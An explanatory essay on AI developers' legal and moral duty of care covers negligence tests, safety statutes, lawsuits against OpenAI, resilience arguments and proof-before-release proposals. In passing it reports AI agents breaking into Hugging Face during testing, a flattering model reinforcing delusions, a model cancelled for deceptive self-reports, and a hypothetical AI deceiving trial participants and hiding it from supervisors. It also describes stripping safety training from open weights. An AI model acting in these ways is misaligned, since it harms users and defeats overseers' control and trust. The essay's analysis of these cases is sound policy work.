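People who never buy from a developer may still be able to sue it if its model injures them. In many countries, anyone who creates a foreseeable risk of injury owes the people at risk reasonable care. Supporters of this view think the same duty should determine how much a developer invests in safety, so that it spends whatever reasonable care costs, even if customers would not have paid for it.

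### Why developers have a duty

A developer earns money from a product that puts other people at risk. The developer knows more about the risk than anyone else, because it runs the tests and can see how people use the model. It can also respond by retraining the model, adding a filter or postponing a release. A parent whose child talks to a chatbot every night can do none of this, and may not know about the conversations.

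Most risks never turn into harm, and philosophers disagree about why imposing them would wrong anyone. John Oberdiek argues in *Imposing Risk* (2017) that imposing a risk on people takes away their safe options. If someone buries a mine in a field, a person who crosses unharmed has still lost the option of crossing safely. By this reasoning, a developer that poorly secures its model's weights wrongs people even if nobody steals them. But driving a car takes away safe options too, and few people think every careful driver wrongs every pedestrian.

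Sven Ove Hansson's *The Ethics of Risk* (2013) offers a way to separate the two cases. Hansson thinks everyone has a right not to be put at risk, but that others may override it if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. A large benefit to other people is not enough. Pedestrians themselves gain from driving, through ambulances and deliveries, and most of them also ride in cars.

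An adult who drafts letters with a chatbot easily meets this condition, because they know that the chatbot makes mistakes and they get something in return. But people can accept only the risks they know about, so a user who accepts that a chatbot is sometimes wrong has not necessarily accepted the risk from a test its developer skipped.

Children cannot give this kind of consent, and adults can lose the ability to give it. Someone who agreed to the terms of use in January may be delusional by June, when the chatbot starts to confirm the delusion. Third parties, such as a patient whose hospital shuts down after an AI-assisted cyberattack, have not agreed to anything. The patient may have gained from AI in other ways, perhaps through a better drug, so Hansson's condition could still allow some risk to that patient, but it would hardly allow a risk that the developer could have removed cheaply.

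### Whether people may use a carelessly made model

A model can be worth using even if its developer has done too little to make it safe. In the earlier cyberattack example, a developer that counted only its own losses left everyone facing $250 million of expected harm. If its model also brings benefits worth $3 billion, the world is better off with it. The developer is still at fault, because it could have provided the same benefits with much less danger.

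A model's benefits are a reason to release it, but they do not excuse leaving out a safeguard that would have preserved those benefits. Some safeguards do reduce the benefits, for instance by making a model refuse a vaccine researcher's questions, and that loss counts against those safeguards.

Public use can be justified even when the developer is at fault, if the benefits clearly exceed the remaining harm and reach the people at risk. Time saved for office workers would not, by itself, justify endangering hospital patients. Where the benefits don't reach the people at risk, narrower use may still be acceptable, such as access for adults only or a version without the dangerous ability.

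Users are responsible for what they do with a model. Someone who has a chatbot write scam emails is committing fraud, and a nurse who copies a dose from it without checking is careless. But a person who asks for a recipe adds almost nothing to the risk of a stolen model or a biological weapon, and can't reduce either risk. A single subscriber also has little financial influence, since $20 a month is less than one hundred-millionth of Anthropic's revenue at its rate in the first half of 2026. Subscribers still have some reason to switch to a safer model that is equally good, because a few million of them together could change a developer's behaviour. A government or a bank has a much stronger reason, because it can demand better safeguards before it signs a contract.

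A developer can still be liable for an injury when the user was partly at fault. In most US states, if a jury finds the injured person 20% responsible, the court reduces the damages by 20% and the developer pays the rest.

### Judge Hand's test

*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) concludes that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing US law. A tort is a wrong for which the injured person can sue. To win a negligence case, the injured person must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to meet it, and thereby caused the injury.

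The best-known test for a lack of care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was away. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of keeping someone aboard, B, with the probability of an accident, P, and the resulting loss, L. The owner had taken too little care if:

B < P × L

Most safeguards reduce a risk without removing it, so P is the amount by which the safeguard lowers the probability of harm, and the right-hand side is the expected harm it would prevent.

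Suppose that 40 people die by suicide each year after a chatbot has made their crisis worse. A detector that recognises a crisis, blocks harmful replies and shows a helpline number would prevent ten of these deaths. Preventing them is worth $100 million a year, at the $10 million per death that US agencies use. The detector costs $30 million a year to run, and it also interrupts novelists and worried friends, who lose help worth another $20 million. The total cost of $50 million is less than the $100 million benefit, so the developer is negligent if it leaves the detector out. The table includes a further precaution.

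| Safeguard | Burden per year | Deaths prevented | Value of harm prevented | Required by the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis detector | $50 million | 10 | $100 million | Yes |
| Staff review of every conversation it flags | $200 million more | 3 more | $30 million more | No |

Together, the two safeguards cost $250 million and prevent $130 million of harm. A developer could make omitting the detector look reasonable by discussing only the combined figures, so a court has to consider each precaution separately.

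The answer also depends on how many people use the product. A start-up with a hundredth of the users would expect the detector to prevent one death every ten years, a benefit worth $1 million a year. If the detector cost the start-up $5 million a year, the test would not require it.

Juries rarely work through these sums. Under California's standard instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, they decide how "a reasonably careful person" would have acted in the same situation. A company that does the sums may even face higher damages for it. W. Kip Viscusi found in *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000) that mock jurors tended to set higher punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant, when a carmaker had weighed the cost of a safer design against the lives it would save.

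The jurors' reaction has some support in moral philosophy. Under Hand's test, a dollar saved by the company counts the same as a dollar of harm to the victim. Someone who thinks people in crisis have a right to protection might also require the staff review, especially from a company with revenue of $30 billion a year.

### Comparing a chatbot with a safer design

An injured person may also be able to sue over a product defect. Courts often assess a design defect by comparing the product with a feasible alternative. Under one California jury instruction, the injured person must show that the design was a substantial factor in the harm. The company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury considers how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible at the time, and what the cost and disadvantages of that design would have been.

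Suppose a chatbot stays in a romantic role when a teenager says she wants to die. The obvious alternative is a chatbot that drops the role and offers help but is otherwise the same. If the change is inexpensive and a competitor has already made it, the original design is hard to defend. A chatbot that refused to discuss sadness at all would be a poor alternative, because it would turn away many people it could have helped.

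US courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product. In 2025, a federal trial court in Florida held that a chatbot was a product and refused to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's suicide. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before the court decided whether the company was liable. In the European Union, a new product liability directive explicitly covers software, including AI, placed on the market after December 9, 2026.

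Ramakrishnan has doubts about relying on product law. A model's behaviour emerges from training, so the developer's mistake may be inadequate testing rather than a design choice. Product law also applies only to things a company sells or distributes, so it would not cover a model that escapes during an internal test. And it focuses on what consumers expect. For example, a US appeals court rejected a claim by victims of a fertiliser bomb against the fertiliser's maker because they could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect.

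Negligence covers all these situations, but it usually gives no remedy for purely financial or emotional harm, so a customer defrauded by an AI sales agent might have no claim against a careless developer. Ramakrishnan would have judges extend the duty of care to cases where the model does something that would be a crime or a serious wrong if a person did it. The jury could also infer negligence without further evidence after a flagrant malfunction, such as a chatbot urging a child to commit suicide.

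### What current statutes require

Negligence law mostly applies after someone is hurt. The European Union, California and New York have also passed laws that require developers to act beforehand. The table shows the strictest safety duties in these laws as of December 2026.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
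| Who has the strictest duties | Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ training calculations | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ calculations and revenue above $500 million | Similar to California |
| Main safety duties | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, report critical incidents | Similar to California, with faster incident reports |
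| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Required spending on safety | No set amount | No set amount | No set amount |

The EU's voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closest to a spending rule. Its signatories promise to give the people responsible for managing serious risks suitable staff, money and compute, but each company decides the amounts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

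In SB 53's findings, California's legislature wrote that public safety depends partly on developers taking due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". The law's duties are narrower, and a developer could comply by publishing an unambitious safety framework and following it. Legislators in California and New York have tried to go further. California's SB 1047 would have required reasonable care against catastrophic harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. New York's original bill would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments removed the ban.

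Ordinary negligence law still matters even for developers that comply with every statute. Since January 2026, California has also barred defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

### The Raine case

The best-known private suit is *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August, alleging that ChatGPT had given him explicit instructions, according to 860 AM The Answer's *CA, Delaware attorneys general concerned about OpenAI*.

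Part of the complaint is about safety investment. The parents allege that OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by one day and squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. They also allege that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time for testing. If these allegations are true, the burden in Hand's test includes the cost of a later launch. The family would still have to show that more testing would have made a difference.

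OpenAI denies that it was careless. It told the court in November 2025 that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly before release, including for effects on users' mental health, and that the model had passed. It said that Adam had a history of mental illness, that he had broken its terms of use, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The terms of use are the weakest part of this defence, since a company can easily foresee that teenagers will ignore them. The repeated advice to seek help is better evidence of care, but OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

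Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer had argued that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Every developer claimed to have taken reasonable precautions. Both sides therefore accept that developers must take precautions, but disagree about how many were enough.

### The government cases

In June 2026, Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI. Its claims include negligence, strict liability (liability regardless of care), deceptive practices and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General also wants the court to hold Sam Altman personally liable. According to NBC Palm Springs (2026), OpenAI responded that it keeps training ChatGPT to recognise acute distress and guide people towards real help.

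On October 14, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. According to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violent attacks. Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026) reports that they want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards. OpenAI replied that "no system can be perfect". It pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users, and said many other AI products lack such protections.

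California sued OpenAI on November 16 over its models' break-in at Hugging Face in July. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). It also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which the company lost control of AI agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 to the public (Xinhua, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*).

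OpenAI's spokesperson said California's suit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company also said it had published technical and independent reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards.

California's claims rest on unfair competition and public nuisance law. Foreseeability matters here, as it does in negligence, but the state must also prove deception or a threat to the public, and a company can be careless without misleading anyone. Two OpenAI organisations could each face a penalty of $2,500 per violation. Together they would owe $400,000 if the court counted 80 incidents, or $5 billion if it counted a million misled users. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could affect safety spending more than a $400,000 penalty.

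The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, is also investigating. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the agency had sought documents from both companies about incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. These demands for evidence do not establish that either company broke the law, and the claims in the state suits are also still allegations.

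### Whether industry custom is enough

Hand rejected common practice as a complete defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugboats had lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the warnings. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but Hand held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. By that reasoning, OpenAI could be failing to take reasonable care even if every other major developer has as much trouble controlling its agents.

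In practice, custom still has a lot of influence. A jury needs someone to explain what a careful developer would have done, and Ramakrishnan points out that many independent experts used to work for the leading developers or depend on them for access to models. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislators could impose extra penalties when a developer omits a precaution that a comparable developer already used and a catastrophe follows. This would make the most careful company's precautions the standard for the others.

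Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that negligence law gives developers too little reason to invent new precautions, because reasonable care requires only well-established ones. Weil favours strict liability because a developer would then save money by adopting any new safeguard that cost less than the damages it avoided.

Ramakrishnan answers that strict liability would also discourage useful help. If a developer had to pay whenever someone misused information about safe doses of a medicine, the developer would train the model to tell everyone else too little. Ramakrishnan also argues that releasing a model can be negligent if nobody knows how to make it safe enough. This answers part of Weil's objection, but a court would have to be willing to rule that a popular product should have stayed off the market.

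### Proving that the missing care caused the harm

In civil cases, an injured person usually has to show that the missing precaution would more likely than not have prevented the injury. The crisis detector would have prevented ten of 40 deaths, so each family can show only a 25% chance that it would have saved their relative. Under a strict reading of the rule, all 40 families lose and the developer pays nothing, even though its carelessness caused ten deaths. If the detector could have prevented 24 of the deaths, all 40 families could win.

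Courts have often relaxed this rule when it would have defeated a whole group of deserving claims, notably in asbestos cases. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi wrote that if an act is negligent because it raises the risk of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may conclude that the act caused it. Ramakrishnan expects courts to treat AI cases similarly when the evidence of carelessness is strong.

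Misuse by strangers is harder to trace. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can keep records of what an attacker asked. If it releases the weights for anyone to download, there may be no record linking the model to the attack. A developer could therefore lower its chance of being sued by releasing the weights, even though doing so is riskier.

The threat of lawsuits can also discourage testing. A developer that looks for harm creates documents that an injured person's lawyers can use to show it knew of the danger. For this reason, Ramakrishnan wants regulators or independent experts to make sure developers investigate risks before anyone is hurt.

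### Harm larger than the company

A company cannot pay more than it owns, so damages above that amount do not deter it any further. Ramakrishnan describes a developer with $5 billion in assets, whose model might cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The developer can choose among three safety programmes. The table shows the cost of each programme plus the expected harm, first for society and then for the developer, which is strictly liable but can lose at most $5 billion.

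| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Total cost to society | Total cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

Society would want the comprehensive programme, but a developer that cared only about money would choose the basic one. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives better incentives here than strict liability, because a careful developer can avoid paying damages. This is true if courts accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, because the developer would then choose it, since $50 million is less than $60 million. But if courts required the comprehensive programme, the developer would still choose the basic one and accept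 a small chance of bankruptcy.

Weil proposes making developers pay for catastrophes that nearly happened. In one example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 participants, causing each $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as compensation.

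US courts would probably resist such an award. They usually reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court has said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation are constitutional. This one would be 200 times. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could relax the requirement of malice or recklessness. A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that never happened. Weil replies that regulators face the same problem, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed.

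The proposal also depends on near misses being common. If only one in ten such systems causes a smaller accident that reaches court, a developer expects to pay $200 million rather than $2 billion for the risk. Weil concedes that developers may take too much risk if they are confident that no near miss will expose them to liability.

To make developers face the cost earlier, Weil would require them to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for models with more dangerous abilities. The insurer would want evidence of safety before release, so an overconfident developer would have to persuade a company with its own money at stake. But requiring tens of billions of dollars in coverage, far more than OpenAI's reported $300 million, could keep the most capable models off the market unless investors supplied the money instead. Weil accepts this consequence and argues that a developer that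 can find neither an insurer nor enough capital should not deploy the model.

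## The view that most safety work belongs to deployers and public institutions

Lawsuits and compulsory insurance put pressure on developers to prevent harm, but other organisations could often prevent it too, such as the email provider that delivers a scam or the hospital that puts a chatbot on its website. People who hold this view want those organisations to do most of the safety work, with public money for work that nobody else has enough reason to fund. On this view, a developer with a modest safety budget may be spending enough.

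### What a model cannot see

The best-known version of the argument is *AI safety is not a model property*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024). Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal emails people to trick them into opening a harmful link or file. The email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment, but a colleague could send exactly the same words. The danger is in the attachment, which the model doesn't have, so it would have to refuse all requests for emails to reliably avoid writing phishing emails.

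Guessing which requests come from criminals also works badly. Suppose one in 10,000 requests for a business email comes from a criminal, and a filter catches 90% of those while wrongly refusing 1% of honest requests. Out of a million requests, the filter blocks 90 from criminals and about 10,000 from honest users, and the criminals can still write the emails themselves.

Narayanan and Kapoor see the same problem with biological weapons and propaganda. Most questions that someone would ask while making a biological weapon are ordinary questions about biology. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of the news and add the misleading context later.

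They therefore want most defences against misuse to be placed where attackers use a model's output, such as in email scanners and systems that detect fake accounts on social media. They would also change the purpose of red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, so that it gives early warning of what criminals can now do. They want outsiders to lead it, because a developer that builds a powerful attack tool for its own tests may discover a danger it cannot remove, and would then have to admit that it was releasing the model anyway.

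Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for sexual images of children, which models should refuse to make because they are harmful in any context. Their argument is mainly about misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to accidents. They exclude bad medical advice from the argument because studying the model itself makes sense in that case.

### Resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) extend the argument to catastrophes. They recommend resilience as the main approach, which means preparing society to limit damage and recover from it. A hospital with tested backups might lose a day to a cyberattack instead of a month, whichever AI model the attacker used, and even if the attacker used none. Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, partly because a failure at one of them could then affect everyone.

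Resilience takes time to build, so the argument is stronger if AI changes the world slowly. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, expects the transformative effects to unfold "over decades". He concludes that "we have work to do but we're on track" in preparing for catastrophic risks. He and his co-author have kept to this position in a later Knight Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, and urge readers in its subtitle not to "skip the hard work of AI governance". Someone who expects dangerous abilities to arrive within a year or two has much less reason to rely on institutions that take a decade to adapt.

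### The least-cost avoider

Narayanan and Kapoor briefly mention a principle from the economics of law that Guido Calabresi developed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Under this principle, the law should keep the combined cost of accidents and precautions low by placing responsibility on the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. If a developer could prevent a $10 million loss for $4 million and an email provider could do it for $1 million, making the developer responsible would waste $3 million.

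Knowledge matters as well as cost. In a 1972 article, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff asked who is best placed to compare the costs of an accident with the costs of avoiding it, and to act on the answer. An organisation that could prevent a harm cheaply won't do so if it can't know about the danger.

For the phishing email, the least-cost avoider is usually the email provider. It can see the link, the sender's address and thousands of similar messages, and its scanner also catches phishing emails written without AI. But a developer that runs its own model can notice an account asking for 300 emails in the name of the same bank. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that judging an account by its history is much easier than judging a single request, so the developer should monitor accounts for such patterns.

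The hospital's chatbot is a harder case. Suppose it tells a parent to give a child an adult dose. The hospital could pass every question about doses to a pharmacist for $50,000 a year, while the developer would have to spend $5 million a year to make the model reliable on children's doses. If only this hospital uses the model for such questions, the hospital is the least-cost avoider. If 1,000 hospitals do, their separate checks cost $50 million a year, and the developer can prevent the same errors for a tenth of that. With these figures, responsibility shifts to the developer once more than 100 hospitals use the model for these questions.

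When an agent breaks into a computer system, responsibility depends on who set it to work and what they could control. A company that gives an agent access to its whole network could often have given it less access. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI had both built the models and run the test. It could have isolated the test properly, whereas Hugging Face had no reason to expect an attack from OpenAI's test.

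### Open-weight models

Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, so its developer is less able to prevent misuse. The developer's filters and account monitoring run on its own computers and don't cover copies running elsewhere. Further training can also remove the model's refusals. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data, as Moonshot did with one of its Kimi models, is harder to reverse, but no developer can recall copies already downloaded. Defenses outside the model, such as an email scanner or a repaired web server, protect against an altered model as well as they do against the original.

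Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some open releases may be harmful. They would judge each kind of misuse by its marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other tools already allow. With a larger group, they found that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, but substantial risk in making sexual images of people without their consent. The result on software flaws dates from 2024, and AI has since become much better at finding them.

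### The PHP flaws of October 2026

By some estimates, more than 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On October 21, 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger take control of a web server without a password. The case is a test of how well institutions defend the public when AI makes serious flaws easier to find.

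In 2024 Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency used public money to fund an audit of PHP's security, which led to the first warning of a deeper problem with memory. A developer working for the PHP Foundation, the non-profit that supports the language, saw signs of the problem while fixing one of the faults the audit had uncovered. The foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains why nobody fixed it then. No one could show how an attack would work, and every proposed repair risked breaking something else. The security team needed consensus and had few people who understood that part of the code, so the work stalled repeatedly, a delay the foundation calls "a structural failure".

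In the summer of 2026 the security firm Calif audited PHP under an OpenAI programme called Patch the Planet. On August 11 Calif reported that the memory problem allowed a serious attack. OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day, and another security firm, Wiz, found another route of attack on August 24. PHP's own developers and the foundation's staff then spent 71 days preparing the release, at times working through weekends. AI helped them check reports, but people worked on every patch. Since July, the team had also dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes the team as a small group of volunteers and contractors with limited time and money.

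The plan was to keep the flaws secret until everyone could install the fix, but they became known about two days early. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that rumours spread on social media and that Calif mistakenly published a video of the attack working. Chainguard, a software supplier that had received the fix in advance, then shipped it before the official release. Attackers could study Chainguard's version to identify the flaw while most PHP users were still unprotected. Chainguard's chief executive said that reports of attacks justified the decision. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) argues that those reports are unconvincing, although *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to October 17. The PHP Foundation brought its release forward by a day.

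Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. Some defences were available before PHP's own fix, including a filter from the security company CrowdSec that could block the attack almost four hours earlier, according to the company's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026). By October 22 attackers had made millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had succeeded, according to Constantin's *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (2026).

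The first serious break-ins came to light within a week. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) reports that a suspected China-linked group took full control of 25 servers on or around October 25. The targets were Palo Alto Networks firewalls, and no WordPress site was known to have been compromised (Arghire 2026, *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress*). The US cybersecurity agency gave federal agencies until October 29 to deal with the flaws (Constantin 2026, *PHP2Shell flaws exploited*).

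Palo Alto Networks had been slower than PHP, with no fix for its own products a day after PHP released one, according to Zorz (2026, *What the PHP2Shell vulnerability means for Fortinet, Cisco and Palo Alto customers*). The attackers also used a Linux flaw that had been public since May, which the company patched only in late November (Arghire 2026, *Palo Alto Networks Patches Fragnesia Flaw Used to Root Firewalls*). PHP's first fix was incomplete too, and its developers corrected it in November along with other critical flaws (Arghire 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

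The known damage was small for flaws in software that most of the web uses, and in December Irei was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) whether the security industry had overreacted. Institutions helped limit the damage, but so did luck. In late October CrowdSec knew of no public attack code that worked reliably against a standard PHP installation. Flaws that were easier to exploit could have done far more harm during the same delays.

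The case supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. The attackers had installed Anthropic's Claude Code and also had an attack tool set up to use models from DeepSeek and Kimi. If Claude had refused every request, they could have turned to the other models, whereas a repaired server resists attacks made with any of them. But the 2024 audit shows that paying to find flaws achieves little without enough people to fix them, and AI developers can help with the fixing. OpenAI's programme benefited people who have never used ChatGPT, so some of the best spending on resilience may come from developers' own safety budgets.

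### The case for work by the developer

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements either way don't help. One reason to work on the model is that a single fix can reach every user. OpenAI could withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o for everyone without asking users to install anything, whereas PHP's developers could only publish their fix and hope that server owners would use it. According to Greig, Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems may never be patched.

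Deployers also know too little about the models they use. A hospital can send a chatbot thousands of test questions, but it usually cannot inspect the training data or retrain the model. It also cannot see whether other hospitals have reported the same errors. If it finds a fault, it can add a filter, complain or switch to another model. Tsoy's travel agencies are in a similar position and pay extra to make up for their provider's missing safety training.

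The argument about context is weaker for agents. A model that writes a phishing email never sees it used to harm the recipient, but an agent that breaks into a server can see the login page, the error messages and the data it copies. It may still misjudge whether the owner has agreed to a security test. Training it to stop and ask in such cases is the developer's job, because few deployers can retrain a model. The deployer can limit which systems the agent can reach, which often takes little effort and works even if the training fails.

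Calabresi's principle is least useful when both the developer and the deployer should act. Suppose an AI agent is expected to cause $40 million of harm a year, and each of them can halve whatever risk remains for $3 million a year. If only one acts, the total cost is $23 million. If both act, it falls to $16 million, so choosing a single least-cost avoider would waste $7 million a year.

### What is left for the developer

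Narayanan and Kapoor think developers still have to block content that is harmful in any context, watch for accounts that misuse their models and publish what they find. They also think developers have a moral duty to bear some of the costs that misuse imposes on society, but say the law has no tool to enforce this. The tax on AI chips that Jones suggests could be such a tool. A developer's safety budget may still be large, because the cost of monitoring accounts rises with the number of users.

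Critics of this view would add safety training and thorough tests of how agents behave to developers' responsibilities. A developer would also owe deployers the information they need to do their part, such as known error rates and advance notice of model changes.

The two accounts differ most on open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor would make whoever hosts a model responsible for monitoring its use, which leaves the original developer with little to do after release. Their critics argue that because the developer loses control of the model at release, it should do more beforehand, while it can still keep the weights private.

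## The view that release must wait for proof of acceptable risk

Some people would demand extra caution before releasing any powerful model, not only open-weight ones. They think a developer must show that the remaining risk is acceptable before it releases a model, and should spend whatever that takes. A company with a weak model might need only a few thousand dollars. Another might spend $10 billion, fail to show that the risk is acceptable, and be unable to release its model.

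This standard is stricter than reasonable care. The developer has to show that its model is safe enough before releasing it, whereas under reasonable care an injured person has to prove carelessness afterwards. The developer also cannot excuse a remaining danger by saying that further precautions cost too much.

### A bar on release and a bar on development

The best-known supporter of requiring proof before release is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook. In the *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), prepared for a US Senate forum, he argued that developers should have to show regulators that a system is safe before releasing it, as the makers of aircraft and medicines already do. Developers train language models to imitate people, so the models may pick up human-like goals, and nobody understands how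 they work internally well enough to say which. By February 2026 he was accusing governments of letting companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth", as Bove (2026) reported in *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*.

"Safe" is hard to define for a general-purpose model. Russell would therefore start with red lines, meaning behaviours that a developer must prove its system will not show. His examples include copying itself, breaking into other computers and defaming real people. A system that crossed a red line would come off the market. He concedes that a model could cross none of the red lines and still do harm.

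OpenAI's models crossed one of these lines in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. A rule that applied only at release would not have stopped them. A thief could also steal a dangerous model before its release.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, wants the bar to apply to development for this reason. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at the institute, proposes a worldwide halt led by the United States and China. People could go on using today's AI, but nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations would need approval and monitoring. The researchers admit that restricting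 research is normally a bad idea, but they want governments to restrict research into better algorithms because the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about two thirds each year.

Scher and colleagues want the halt to begin before anyone trains a dangerous model. Once such a model exists, inspectors would have to control every use of it as well as any new training. Many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%, and Scher and colleagues point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. They would consider lifting the halt once researchers had been solving alignment problems for several years and agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence, which they think could take decades.

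Some developers have set bars of both kinds for themselves. Eight of the twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* include conditions for halting development, although Anthropic has since dropped its commitment to pause. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had expected to put into ChatGPT the following month. According to Kanchwala (2026) in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, the model had done worse than its predecessor in tests of whether it stayed within its authorised task and how it reported its own actions. "I think it's about time," Russell told The Information, in *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. But requiring a model to be at least as safe as its predecessor is much weaker than requiring acceptable risk, because the predecessor may also have been too dangerous.

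### How a safety case works

A developer would normally present its proof as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a stated use. British law has required safety cases from offshore oil and gas operators since the 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Each operator has to persuade the regulator that it has found and controlled the main dangers on its own platform.

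In a hypothetical safety case for one model and one danger, the developer claims that the model adds at most one in 100,000 to the yearly chance that a beginner makes and releases a known pathogen. The developer argues that this could happen only if three other things happened first, and offers evidence about each.

| What would have to happen | Claimed chance | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A beginner with the money and equipment seriously tries, using the model | 1 in 10 each year | Records of past plots and analysts' estimates |
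| The safeguards fail to stop dangerous help | 1 in 100 | Hired testers got past them in 1 of 100 attempts |
| The help turns a failed attempt into a success | 1 in 100 | A laboratory trial with a harmless microbe, comparing beginners with and without the model |

Multiplying the three chances gives one in 100,000. A good reviewer would question the second one because the testers' result is for a single attempt. A determined person would keep trying, and after 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through. The total risk would be about one in 1,600 a year. To defend its claim, the developer would have to show that it closes suspicious accounts after a few attempts. If it published the weights, an attacker could remove the safeguards, which would raise the risk to one in 1,000.

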